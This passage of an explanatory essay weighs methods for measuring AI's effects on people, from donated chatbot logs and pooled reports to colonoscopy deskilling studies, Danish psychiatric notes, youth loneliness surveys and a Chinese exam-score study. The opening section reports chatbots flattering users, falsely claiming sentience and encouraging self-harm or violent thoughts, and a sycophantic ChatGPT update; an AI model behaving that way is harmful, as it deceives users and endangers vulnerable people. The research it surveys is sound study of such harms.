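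The chatbots flattered users or agreed with them excessively in more than 70% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts.

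Logs like these can prove that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user and show how long the relationship had lasted. They can also show which model replied if its name is in the file, but the researchers could not identify the model for nine of the 19 people. The logs cannot show how common such conversations are, because nobody knows how many people had similar ones and never came forward.

The sample also has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so all 19 people had them because of how the sample was chosen. Without logs from similar people who stayed well, we can't tell whether the flattery was unusual. ChatGPT may have flattered millions of others at the time who did not develop delusions.

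Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. A chatbot's declarations of love might keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot would also both talk longer and draw out more declarations. Moore and colleagues present the finding as a correlation and call for studies that can test causation.

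### Pooling reports from many users

A person who has had one bad conversation usually can't tell whether it was a fluke. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find out, which they first proposed in 2025. An organisation chooses one AI system and invites anyone the system affects to report problems. It decides in advance what kind of pattern would make it act, then pools the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns. The action might be an investigation, a public warning or a return to an earlier version of the model.

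Their main example is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which American health agencies run. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since some people would have fallen ill anyway, so the agencies look for problems that people report more often than expected. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, an analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men.

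Regulators screen reports about medicines in a similar way. A common calculation is:

reporting ratio = share of reports about one product that mention a problem ÷ share of reports about other products that mention it

If 40 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 10 of 1,000 about its competitors, the ratio would be 4. The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which makes it attractive for AI. But a newspaper story about delusions and that chatbot could also raise the ratio. If the company fixed a fault that had caused half of the other reports, the ratio would rise too, because delusions would make up a larger share of those that remained. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't provide an estimate of risk.

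Vaccines are also easier to study this way because a vaccination happens on a known date, health agencies know roughly how many doses people have received, and many side effects appear within days. A chatbot user may have thousands of conversations over several months before anything goes wrong.

Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Social media sometimes serves part of the same purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse conspiracy theories, and withdrew it about a week later after users posted examples online. At about the same time, people on Reddit described delusions that had developed over weeks, but these did not bring such a quick response. Dai and colleagues suggest that flattery was unusually easy to turn into a popular post, and that readers could immediately see it was happening to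 everyone.

According to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), the Human Line Project, a support group, has since collected 185 reports through an online survey, and pairs of clinicians working with King's College London classified them. These reports are not fully independent of Moore and colleagues' study, because the Human Line Project also supplied some of that study's logs and a few people may appear in both.

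Pooled reports can include people who have no chat history to donate. Dai and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. If applicants who thought they had been treated unfairly reported this along with their ethnic group, a charity could check whether one group reported problems unusually often. Pooled reporting is therefore one of the few methods that could cover ambient exposure, but like incident reports, it depends on people suspecting that something is wrong.

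Some groups also complain more readily than others, and campaigners can flood a system with false reports. A company that runs its own system can ignore the results or keep them private. An outside organisation has less information and often depends on grants, as the tooth survey did. Whoever collects the reports also needs to act on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues found no sign that the bureau had acted on patterns across complaints.

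### What a chat history gives away

A chat history may reveal far more about its donor than a baby tooth, which reveals very little to anyone without a laboratory. Karnam and colleagues found personal information in 35% of conversations, including details of the donors' health, finances and feelings. A street, an employer and a rare illness may be enough to identify someone, even without a name.

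Researchers have tried to protect donors' privacy in several ways. Karnam and colleagues never collected the profile file, and they plan to delete the chats within three years of finishing the project. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details before their analysis and will not release the full logs. Zhang and colleagues used software to paraphrase every example they published.

Using AI to label the chats can create another risk by sending them to a second company. Karnam and colleagues chose an OpenAI model partly because OpenAI already had the conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran one of their models on their own computers, which is safer but harder to do with the most capable models.

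Donors can consent only for themselves, but Karnam and colleagues found that information about family or friends was one of the most common kinds. If a woman donates a conversation with ChatGPT about her brother's drinking, he has no say and will probably never know she shared it.

Collecting chat histories from children is even harder. Parents in St. Louis could consent to a study of their child's tooth without learning any of the child's secrets. A teenager may have told a chatbot about violence at home, and asking the parents for permission could put that teenager in danger. Researchers who did not ask the parents would have to decide on their own what to do if they found a plan for suicide. Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults, which avoided these problems but left out teenagers.

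Protecting donors can also make their records less useful. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of donated ChatGPT histories, kept no link between the donors and their chats. This made the donors harder to identify, but they could not have their chats deleted later. Researchers also cannot contact them in twenty years to ask about their health, as the Harvard team did with the people who had donated their teeth.

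## Effects on people in hospital records and surveys

Donated chats show in detail how people use a chatbot, but reveal much less about what happens to them afterwards. Hospitals and polling organisations record less about AI use but more about outcomes, such as how well doctors work, who falls ill and how people feel. AI companies control none of these data. Researchers have begun to search them for signs of AI's effects, and the most careful work so far is on a routine bowel examination.

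### Colonoscopy on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Hospitals use it to judge how well doctors perform colonoscopies, because patients whose doctors have high rates are better protected against bowel cancer.

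AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated how well doctors who had got used to this help performed without it. They used records from four Polish clinics, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski, which introduced the software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

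The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the software arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, about a fifth of its original level. The uncertainty follows from the counts:

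standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) = 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, is a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. If AI caused it, about six more patients in every hundred left with an undetected adenoma. These patients were exposed to AI only indirectly, through their doctors' habits, because the software was off during their examinations.

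This calculation treats the 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, although only 19 doctors performed them. The five women's adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, and the five women account for about 26 of those. Because the result depends heavily on a few doctors, it is weak evidence about doctors in general.

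The clinics also differed a great deal:

| Clinic | Before AI | After AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean. A clinic that reaches 39.7% in one autumn has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to drop the next season regardless of what software it uses. But luck at one clinic does not easily explain why the rate fell at all four.

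### Skill, patients or workload

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the rate because doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex, age and whether the patient had alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss. With the adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived, almost the same as without it. But they divided patients into only two age groups and did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, so they could have missed a change in the kind of patient.

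Another reason to expect such a change is that Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 for most of the year. This freed appointments, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, though their total workload may not have grown much, because they were no longer doing the screening examinations. The researchers could not check this directly because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

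In the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies with AI, or 25.3%. That is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any software, although an earlier randomised trial had found that this product raised detection by about 20%. If the new patients simply had fewer adenomas, that could explain the drop without any loss of skill. Dividing 25.3% by 1.2 gives an expected rate of 21.1% without AI, close to the 22.4% the doctors actually achieved.

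Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers in nearly the opposite way. They suspect that doctors in the earlier trials had already come to rely on AI and did worse than usual without it, which made the software look better than it was. In that case the 20% is too high and the calculation above fails. The Polish data don't show which interpretation is right.

The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the software arrived (0.063) as before (0.062), which favours a loss of skill over healthier patients as the explanation. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous than other adenomas and usually larger. Healthier patients should have had fewer of them, whereas a less attentive doctor would mostly miss small growths. But the averages correspond to only about 49 advanced adenomas before the software arrived and 41 after.

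Records from Polish clinics that had not bought the software would have helped more than any adjustment. If detection rates had also fallen at those clinics that winter, the suspension of screening would be the likely cause. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation as another possible cause. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

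The study took its data from the clinics' own reports, and public bodies paid for the work, so it was independent in the way that matters most here. Several of the researchers had received fees or equipment from Olympus, which made the software, but those ties would be unlikely to encourage anyone to publish a result that reflected badly on the company's product.

### A Norwegian trial with a different result

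In June 2026, a Norwegian team published a larger study that found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was an author of both studies, so the second is not fully independent of the first.

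The Norwegians counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, so a laboratory does not need to confirm that it is an adenoma. But the measure depends on the doctor's estimate of the polyp's size, and these estimates vary considerably between doctors.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
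| Six experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Seven less experienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

The experienced doctors are the right comparison for the Polish group. Their rate fell by 1.1 points from the first phase to the last. The same formula as before gives a 95% interval from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A lasting loss as large as the one in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a loss of two or three points is quite possible.

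The trial was too small to show more about either group separately. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. By the usual formula, a sample of that size has only about an even chance of detecting such a change, and the customary 80% chance requires almost 1,400 colonoscopies per phase. The two groups combined reached that number, but a gain among beginners could then hide a loss among experienced doctors.

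The beginners' results are particularly hard to interpret. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first. They had probably improved with practice by then, which could have concealed some harm from relying on AI. Their patients had also changed, with fewer cases of inflammatory bowel disease in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely by the last phase. A loss that occurs only while doctors are still using the software may disappear after they stop.

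If that is right, "deskilling" is a misleading word for what happened in Poland. Doctors who recover their old detection rate still know how to recognise an adenoma, but they had become less careful because they were used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused. This would still matter to anyone examined on a day without AI, but it would be easier to fix, because reminding doctors to concentrate is easier than retraining them.

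A study by Okumura and colleagues makes the timing explanation less convincing. The doctors in the study also kept doing some colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rates did not fall over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because three years of practice could have made up for a loss of skill.

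The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. The detection rate in the four Polish clinics fell, but it is unclear whether AI was responsible. The Norwegian results make a large and permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely.

### Chatbots in Danish psychiatric notes

A detection rate is useful because doctors look for adenomas in every patient who has a colonoscopy. Psychiatric staff don't check every patient for harm from chatbots, so researchers in Denmark had to look for cases that somebody had happened to write down.

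Researchers searched the electronic notes of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. The services had 53,974 patients between September 2022 and June 2025, and staff wrote about 10.7 million notes in that time. The researchers searched for 22 terms for chatbots and ChatGPT and found at least one in 181 notes on 126 patients. After reading these notes, they agreed that those on 38 patients were compatible with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use.

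Fortune (2026) correctly reported that the study screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients, but that number could make the evidence seem more extensive than it was, because the findings about harm come from 38 people. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told reporters that the results support the team's hypothesis that chatbots can have significant negative consequences for people with mental illness.

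The harms went beyond delusions and mania. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, mentions five notes about patients who had used a chatbot to help them restrict their eating. It adds that other patients had benefited from a chatbot's companionship. A search for harm cannot show whether chatbots helped more of the patients than they hurt, even if all 38 cases were real.

The 38 cases among 53,974 patients don't give a rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. (The cases are 0.07% of all the patients, or about one in 1,400. OpenAI's figure for weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but that is a coincidence.) The count of 38 is also incomplete because, as PsyPost explains, staff did not routinely ask patients about their use of technology. The search terms were mostly about ChatGPT, so the researchers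 probably missed people who used other chatbots.

If 20,000 of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded one in ten of the harmful cases, there would have been 380 cases, or 1.9% of users, which is 27 times the apparent rate. If staff instead recorded every case, but half of the 38 patients would have become just as ill anyway, the rate among the same 20,000 users would be about 0.1%. Both sets of assumptions fit the published numbers.

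Notes mentioning possible harm became more frequent over time, but that does not mean the harm did. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that part of the increase is probably due to greater staff awareness. Østergaard still thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". If most of the cases already found are genuine, that may be right about the number of cases, since so few patients were asked.

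The notes are weaker still as evidence of cause. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and may type to a chatbot all night, so heavy use can be an early symptom of the illness. People with delusions also often build them from whatever is around them. A patient who thinks ChatGPT is sending secret messages might have believed the same of the television in 1990. Notes on either patient would mention a chatbot and a worsening illness, so a careful reader could reasonably call them compatible with harm.

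Doctors face the same difficulty when they suspect that a drug has made a patient ill. They check whether the symptoms began after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, and came back when the patient started again. A note recording the same pattern with chatbot use would be much better evidence than a note that only mentions a chatbot. Even then, the patient may have stopped using the chatbot because the illness was already improving.

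Østergaard had raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023, so the team was testing its own idea, and the same readers might also have found harm in notes about other technologies. To check, researchers could mix the chatbot notes with notes that mention social media or television, black out the name of the technology, and have clinicians judge them all. The team found notes compatible with harm from chatbots for 38 of 126 patients, or about 30%. If the clinicians found a similar share in each group, there would be little reason to single out chatbots.

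A better study would ask every new patient about chatbot use and then follow them all. This would supply the missing denominator, the number of patients who use chatbots. Researchers could then compare relapses among users and non-users with the same diagnosis, and see whether the use or the relapse came first. They would need to ask patients directly because Denmark's health registers, though excellent for following patients over many years, do not record chatbot use.

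### Loneliness among young people

Surveys can ask everyone the same questions, including people who have never had treatment. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between late May and August and published the results in November 2026. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) gives the exact number of participants as 15,925, although Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, gives it as more than 16,000.

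About 82% of participants had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Most of them also had a close friend they saw in person, since about 93% of all participants did.

The 33% is less certain than it might appear from the size of the survey. In 14 of the countries, Gallup used online samples not drawn at random from the population. Young people who answer online surveys may spend more time online than other young people and be more likely to try an AI companion. The idea of companionship also seems to vary between countries. Almost half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

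The Pinterest Impact Fund partly funded the survey. Pinterest competes for young people's time, though it is not one of the main chatbot companies. The only online activity that the survey linked to lower life satisfaction, after adjusting for other factors, was scrolling through short videos, which participants mostly did on TikTok and Instagram. There is no sign that Pinterest influenced this result, but the survey is more clearly independent of AI companies than of social media companies.

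The loneliness may well have come first. Lonely people have an obvious reason to try an AI companion, and six in ten survey participants said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, which hints that they use other technology in this way. To take invented numbers, suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and 100 of those 200 use an AI companion. Of the other 800, 230 use one. That makes 330 users, or 33% of the total. About 30% of the users are lonely, compared with 15% of the non-users, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anybody.

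A third factor could also produce the link between loneliness and AI companionship. Someone who dreads going home, for example, might be lonely and also prefer to talk to a chatbot. Young people who felt safe at home, had no money worries and got on well with a parent or other caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite situation. Gallup's researchers acknowledge both problems and say they cannot tell from their findings whether loneliness leads to AI companionship or the other way round.

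### Experiments on loneliness

Researchers can avoid the question of which came first by deciding at random who talks to a chatbot. Lonely and sociable people are then equally likely to end up in each group, as are people from happy and unhappy homes.

An experiment at the University of British Columbia compared students who talked to other students with students who talked to a chatbot. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the first group and 2% in the second, according to Antipov's *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (2026). The chatbot did not make students lonelier, but the 2% fall is so small that they might have improved as much without any conversation.

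Other experiments have been more favourable. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review of the research for a wellness app, Moen (2026) reports that a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. The results need not conflict. A chatbot may lift someone's mood for an hour, long enough to show up in a questionnaire straight after the conversation, without giving them any company the following week.

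These experiments seem to count against the simplest explanation of Gallup's result, that talking to a chatbot makes people feel lonely, but they cannot rule out a slower process. A teenager who spends every evening with an AI companion might gradually see less of friends, and an experiment with a few conversations would end long before that happened. The outcome also depends on what the chatbot replaces. The British Columbia results suggest that people lose something when it replaces a friend, but they may lose nothing when it replaces an evening alone with TikTok. Gallup's survey does not establish whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them.

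Repeated surveys give stronger evidence of cause than a single survey, but weaker evidence than an experiment. Researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start and check whether those who used chatbots more became lonelier later. They can also compare people who used chatbots equally at the start and check whether the lonelier ones later used them more. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

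That pattern would be worrying if it is causal, because each change would reinforce the other. But knowing the order of events does not remove confounding. A person whose relationship breaks up in March may start talking to a chatbot in April and feel loneliest in June, when the last friends the couple shared stop calling. The data would show chatbot use before the loneliness, although the break-up caused both. The short experiments and the year-long study make it plausible that chatbots help briefly and harm some heavy users over time, but only a long experiment could test this properly. Researchers would struggle to find volunteers willing to be assigned to take up or give up an AI companion for a year.

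### Which harms each method could find

The Polish study could detect a loss of skill with only 1,443 colonoscopies because adenomas are common and the loss, if it was one, was large. Researchers would need about 31,500 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point instead of six. A national register could supply that many, but a change in patients or appointments could easily move the detection rate by a point as well. The method also works only where somebody already measures performance consistently, and few employers have a measure like the adenoma detection rate for their programmers or managers.

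A survey would be a poor way to look for severe illness. About 5,300 of Gallup's participants had used AI as a companion. If chatbots caused psychosis in one such user in 10,000 each year, the survey would probably include nobody affected. People are also unlikely to fill in a questionnaire during a psychotic episode. Psychiatric services see the severe cases from a whole region, so researchers can find a danger in their notes that a survey of ordinary users would miss, though they cannot tell from the notes how common it is.

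Small changes in mood have to be measured with surveys and experiments, because hardly anyone goes to hospital for feeling slightly lonelier. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores normally vary). A random sample as large as Gallup's could detect a difference half that size between users and non-users. But a difference that small could come entirely from lonely people choosing chatbots, and surveying another 16,000 young people in the same way would measure it more precisely without showing what caused it.

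## Which conditions of the tooth survey AI meets, and what a survey would need

The tooth survey depended on seven conditions. Strontium-90 had practically no source except nuclear fission, and the amount in a finished crown changed only through decay, at a known rate. Parents' forms dated each tooth, and teeth from the early 1950s supplied a baseline. Families could send in teeth without asking the Atomic Energy Commission. Rosenthal's equation converted the strontium-90 level in a tooth into the level in milk, and children born in different years and places had taken in different amounts.

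The main kinds of evidence on AI meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Text traces | Donated chats | Hospital records | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source for the marker | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Stable marker | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Dated record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Baseline from before the exposure | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Obtainable without the company's help | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
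| Known conversion to dose | No | Partly | No | No |
| Groups with different exposure | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Donated chats start only when a person begins using AI, and they contain little information about its effects. Hospital records go back decades but seldom include AI use. These gaps would matter less if researchers had both records for the same people, as Herbert Needleman had lead levels and test scores for the same children.

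The lack of a way to convert AI use into a dose is harder to fix. A picocurie of strontium-90 meant the same thing in every child's tooth, but an hour with a chatbot can mean different things, since one student may spend it having algebra explained and another copying answers.

### Why exposure to AI is hard to define

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed attempt to treat AI as an exposure, like smoke or diet. It uses a distinction from air pollution research between ambient exposure, such as the amount of soot in a city's air, and personal exposure, the amount each resident breathes in. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still be exposed to AI when an algorithm decides their insurance claim, or when they wait longer in an emergency department because software ranked other patients as more urgent.

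Comparing users with non-users therefore measures the effect of more exposure against less. This can still be useful, because Rosenthal had no unexposed children either and compared birth years and regions instead. But Rosenthal could measure how much less strontium-90 the Californian children had absorbed, and nobody has a comparable measure of AI exposure for people who don't use it.

One person's use of AI can also affect others. Most statistical methods assume that this doesn't happen, and that everyone who receives a treatment receives the same one (the stable unit treatment value assumption). Parikh and colleagues point out that AI violates both parts. Recommendation algorithms learn from what everybody does, so one teenager's behaviour alters what friends see. Or suppose half a class uses AI for homework, and the teacher responds to the better marks by explaining less. If the users'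 exam scores fall by ten points and the other students' scores by four, a comparison within the class will show a loss of only six points.

A chatbot adapts its replies to each user, so two people who use the same app for an hour a day may have had very different conversations, and an average over the two might describe neither. The product also changes between measurements. A child who drank milk in 1958 and again in 1963 took in the same isotope both times, but people surveyed in January and July may have used two different models under one brand name.

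Parikh and colleagues add that AI can help as well as harm. Chatbots help patients understand medical terms and reach people who have no therapist, and moderate use might be good for someone whom heavy use would hurt. A survey would therefore need to report more than averages. If AI raised the test scores of 500 students by five points and lowered those of another 500 by five, the average would not change.

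Parikh and colleagues also explain why company data can't replace a survey of the population. Usage logs contain only users, so relying on them is like studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that they analysed, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, so the logs would miss a large group. But that survey did not cover the participants' health, and the researchers knew of no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

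Their framework is more useful for identifying these problems than for solving them. They acknowledge that even its central distinction is blurred in practice, because a person scrolling through health videos that an algorithm selected is exposed in both ways at once.

### The politics of measurement

Exposure can be defined in many ways, so somebody has to choose a definition, and that choice can decide the result. Miranda Bogen makes this argument in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, using the history of chemical and radiation safety. Bogen writes that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions, without ever having to make an openly political claim.

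Her best example is close to the subject of the tooth survey. Regulators have long assumed that every dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If a dose of 100 units causes cancer in one person in a hundred, and a million people each receive one unit, this assumption implies 100 extra cancers. If doses below five units are safe, there will be none. Studies can rarely settle which is right, because 100 extra cases are too few to detect among the hundreds of thousands that a million people will have anyway. In May 2025, without citing new evidence about cancer, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the proportional model and adopt fixed limits within 18 months.

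AI researchers face the same kind of choice. Suppose that in a group of 10,000 teenagers, 3,500 use a chatbot lightly, 500 use it for hours a day, and the rest don't use one. If 16% of the heavy users are anxious and 10% of everyone else, a study that defines exposure as "any use" will report 10.75% against 10%, which looks trivial. A study that defines it as heavy use will report 16% against 10%. Both results are accurate, so a company could quote the first to play down the harm and a campaign group could quote the second to emphasize it.

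Bogen's remedy comes from a 1983 National Research Council report known as the Red Book. The report separated risk assessment, which estimates how large a harm is and how certain the estimate is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. In a survey of AI, the people who measure anxiety would not also decide how much of it is acceptable. This separation cannot end the argument, since the Atomic Energy Commission and the St. Louis committee mostly agreed about how much strontium-90 there was and still disagreed about whether it was safe.

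Bogen also accepts that the comparison with chemicals has limits. The number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation does not change, but new AI models keep appearing, and a small adjustment can make one much safer or more dangerous. Restricting a system that produces text also raises free-expression questions that restricting asbestos does not. One might also add that a tissue sample can show how much of an industrial chemical a person has absorbed, so toxicologists start with a kind of evidence that AI researchers lack.

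### How many people it would take

Even with a perfect measure of exposure, a small effect needs a large survey. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For two equal groups, the approximate number of people required is:

people per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

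Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with the problem, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which represents the two standards. Suppose 10% of non-users are depressed and AI raises that to 11% among users:

7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.01² = about 14,700

The survey would need about 29,500 people in all. A comparison between two equal halves of the Harvard team's 5,361 tooth donors could reliably detect a rise from 10% only if it reached about 12.4%.

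Effects on rare illnesses are much harder to detect. If an illness affects 25 people in 100,000 each year and AI raises that by the same proportion, to 27.5, the formula gives about 6.6 million people per group, or more than twice the population of Denmark in total. Counting cases over ten years instead of one would reduce this to about 660,000 per group, but by then the participants would have used many different products.

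Mistakes about who was exposed increase the number of people a survey needs. If a quarter of the people in each group belonged in the other, because they forgot they had used AI or did not realise that an app contained it, the depression rates would appear as 10.25% and 10.75%. This halves the measured difference, and because the formula squares that difference, the required number quadruples to about 59,000 per group. For the rare illness it would be about 26 million.

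Non-users are also becoming scarce in some places. If four people in five use AI, the survey of depression needs about 45,000 participants instead of 29,500, because the smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be. Increasing the sample size does not reduce confounding.

### When students start at different times

To deal with confounding, researchers need to compare people whose exposure to AI differed for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Such differences sometimes arise without an experiment, when people start using AI at different times, services go down, or companies change their rules.

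*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the most detailed example. It uses 30 months of exam and homework records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied the records, so no AI company controlled them. In June 2025 the bureau also asked students when they had first used AI, and teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps. Hardly any students had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey.

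For the students who started in a given month, the researchers calculated:

effect = change in adopters' scores − change in never-users' scores over the same months

The calculation uses only changes, so lasting differences between the groups, such as family income, cancel out. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and the average time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in entrance exams, which cover several years of material, fell more slowly. After about two years, they were down 18% in college entrance exams and 24% in high school entrance exams.

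The method gives a wrong estimate if something else that affects scores happened to students when they adopted AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, a comment on the study, gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China, after which their child might both turn to AI and do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that exam scores almost never fell by 20% in six months among students who were not using AI. This happened to only five students in the whole sample, although most students were still non-users in 2022 and 2023 and would have had family troubles too. The two groups' scores had also followed nearly the same path before adoption. Such shocks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though they could explain some of it.

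The study also addresses several of the difficulties that Parikh and colleagues describe. To look for effects on classmates, Strömberg and colleagues checked whether non-users did worse in classes where more students used AI, and found no sign of it. They could also separate kinds of use. About 81% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast with high marks, as they would if they were copying answers. Users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam results to them. A survey that recorded only hours of AI use would have missed this distinction, which seems to matter more than the hours.

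The effect also shrank over time. Five months of AI use lowered students' exam scores by about 25% in early 2023 but by about 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting. An estimate from one year may therefore be out of date by the next.

At 1.4 standard deviations, the loss is large enough to treat with some caution. A leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which the World Bank cites for comparison, found a gain of 0.31. Part of the difference is technical, because scores averaged over many subjects vary less than scores in one subject, and by the more common measure the Chinese effect is about half as large. Still, if 80% of students had lost 13%, the average over all the months since they started, the county's mean exam score would have dropped by about a tenth. Other education bureaus could quickly and cheaply check their own records for a fall of that size.

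A survey could also compare tasks instead of people. According to FutureEd, the working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found that students' behaviour had changed only on problems that are easy to hand to AI, and that the change disappeared when students were supervised. A student who was struggling for another reason, such as their parents moving away, would presumably have struggled with both kinds of problem.

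### Outages, age limits and withdrawn models

Users do not choose when a service breaks down, so outages are a promising source of comparisons. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled 5,868 outages at 30 AI, cloud and software providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Of those at AI developers, 709 lasted between one hour and a day. Wu tested the approach on automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already in use kept trading as before. Traders appear to have relied on AI to write the programs but not to run them.

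Researchers could use the same outage dates to see how many mistakes programmers or doctors make when they lose their usual AI help without warning. They couldn't measure slow harms such as loneliness this way, because the 709 outages lasted less than four hours on average, too short for loneliness to change much. The registry also relies heavily on the companies' own status pages, so it could be missing outages that a company never announced. Some users will also switch to a competitor during an outage instead of going without AI.

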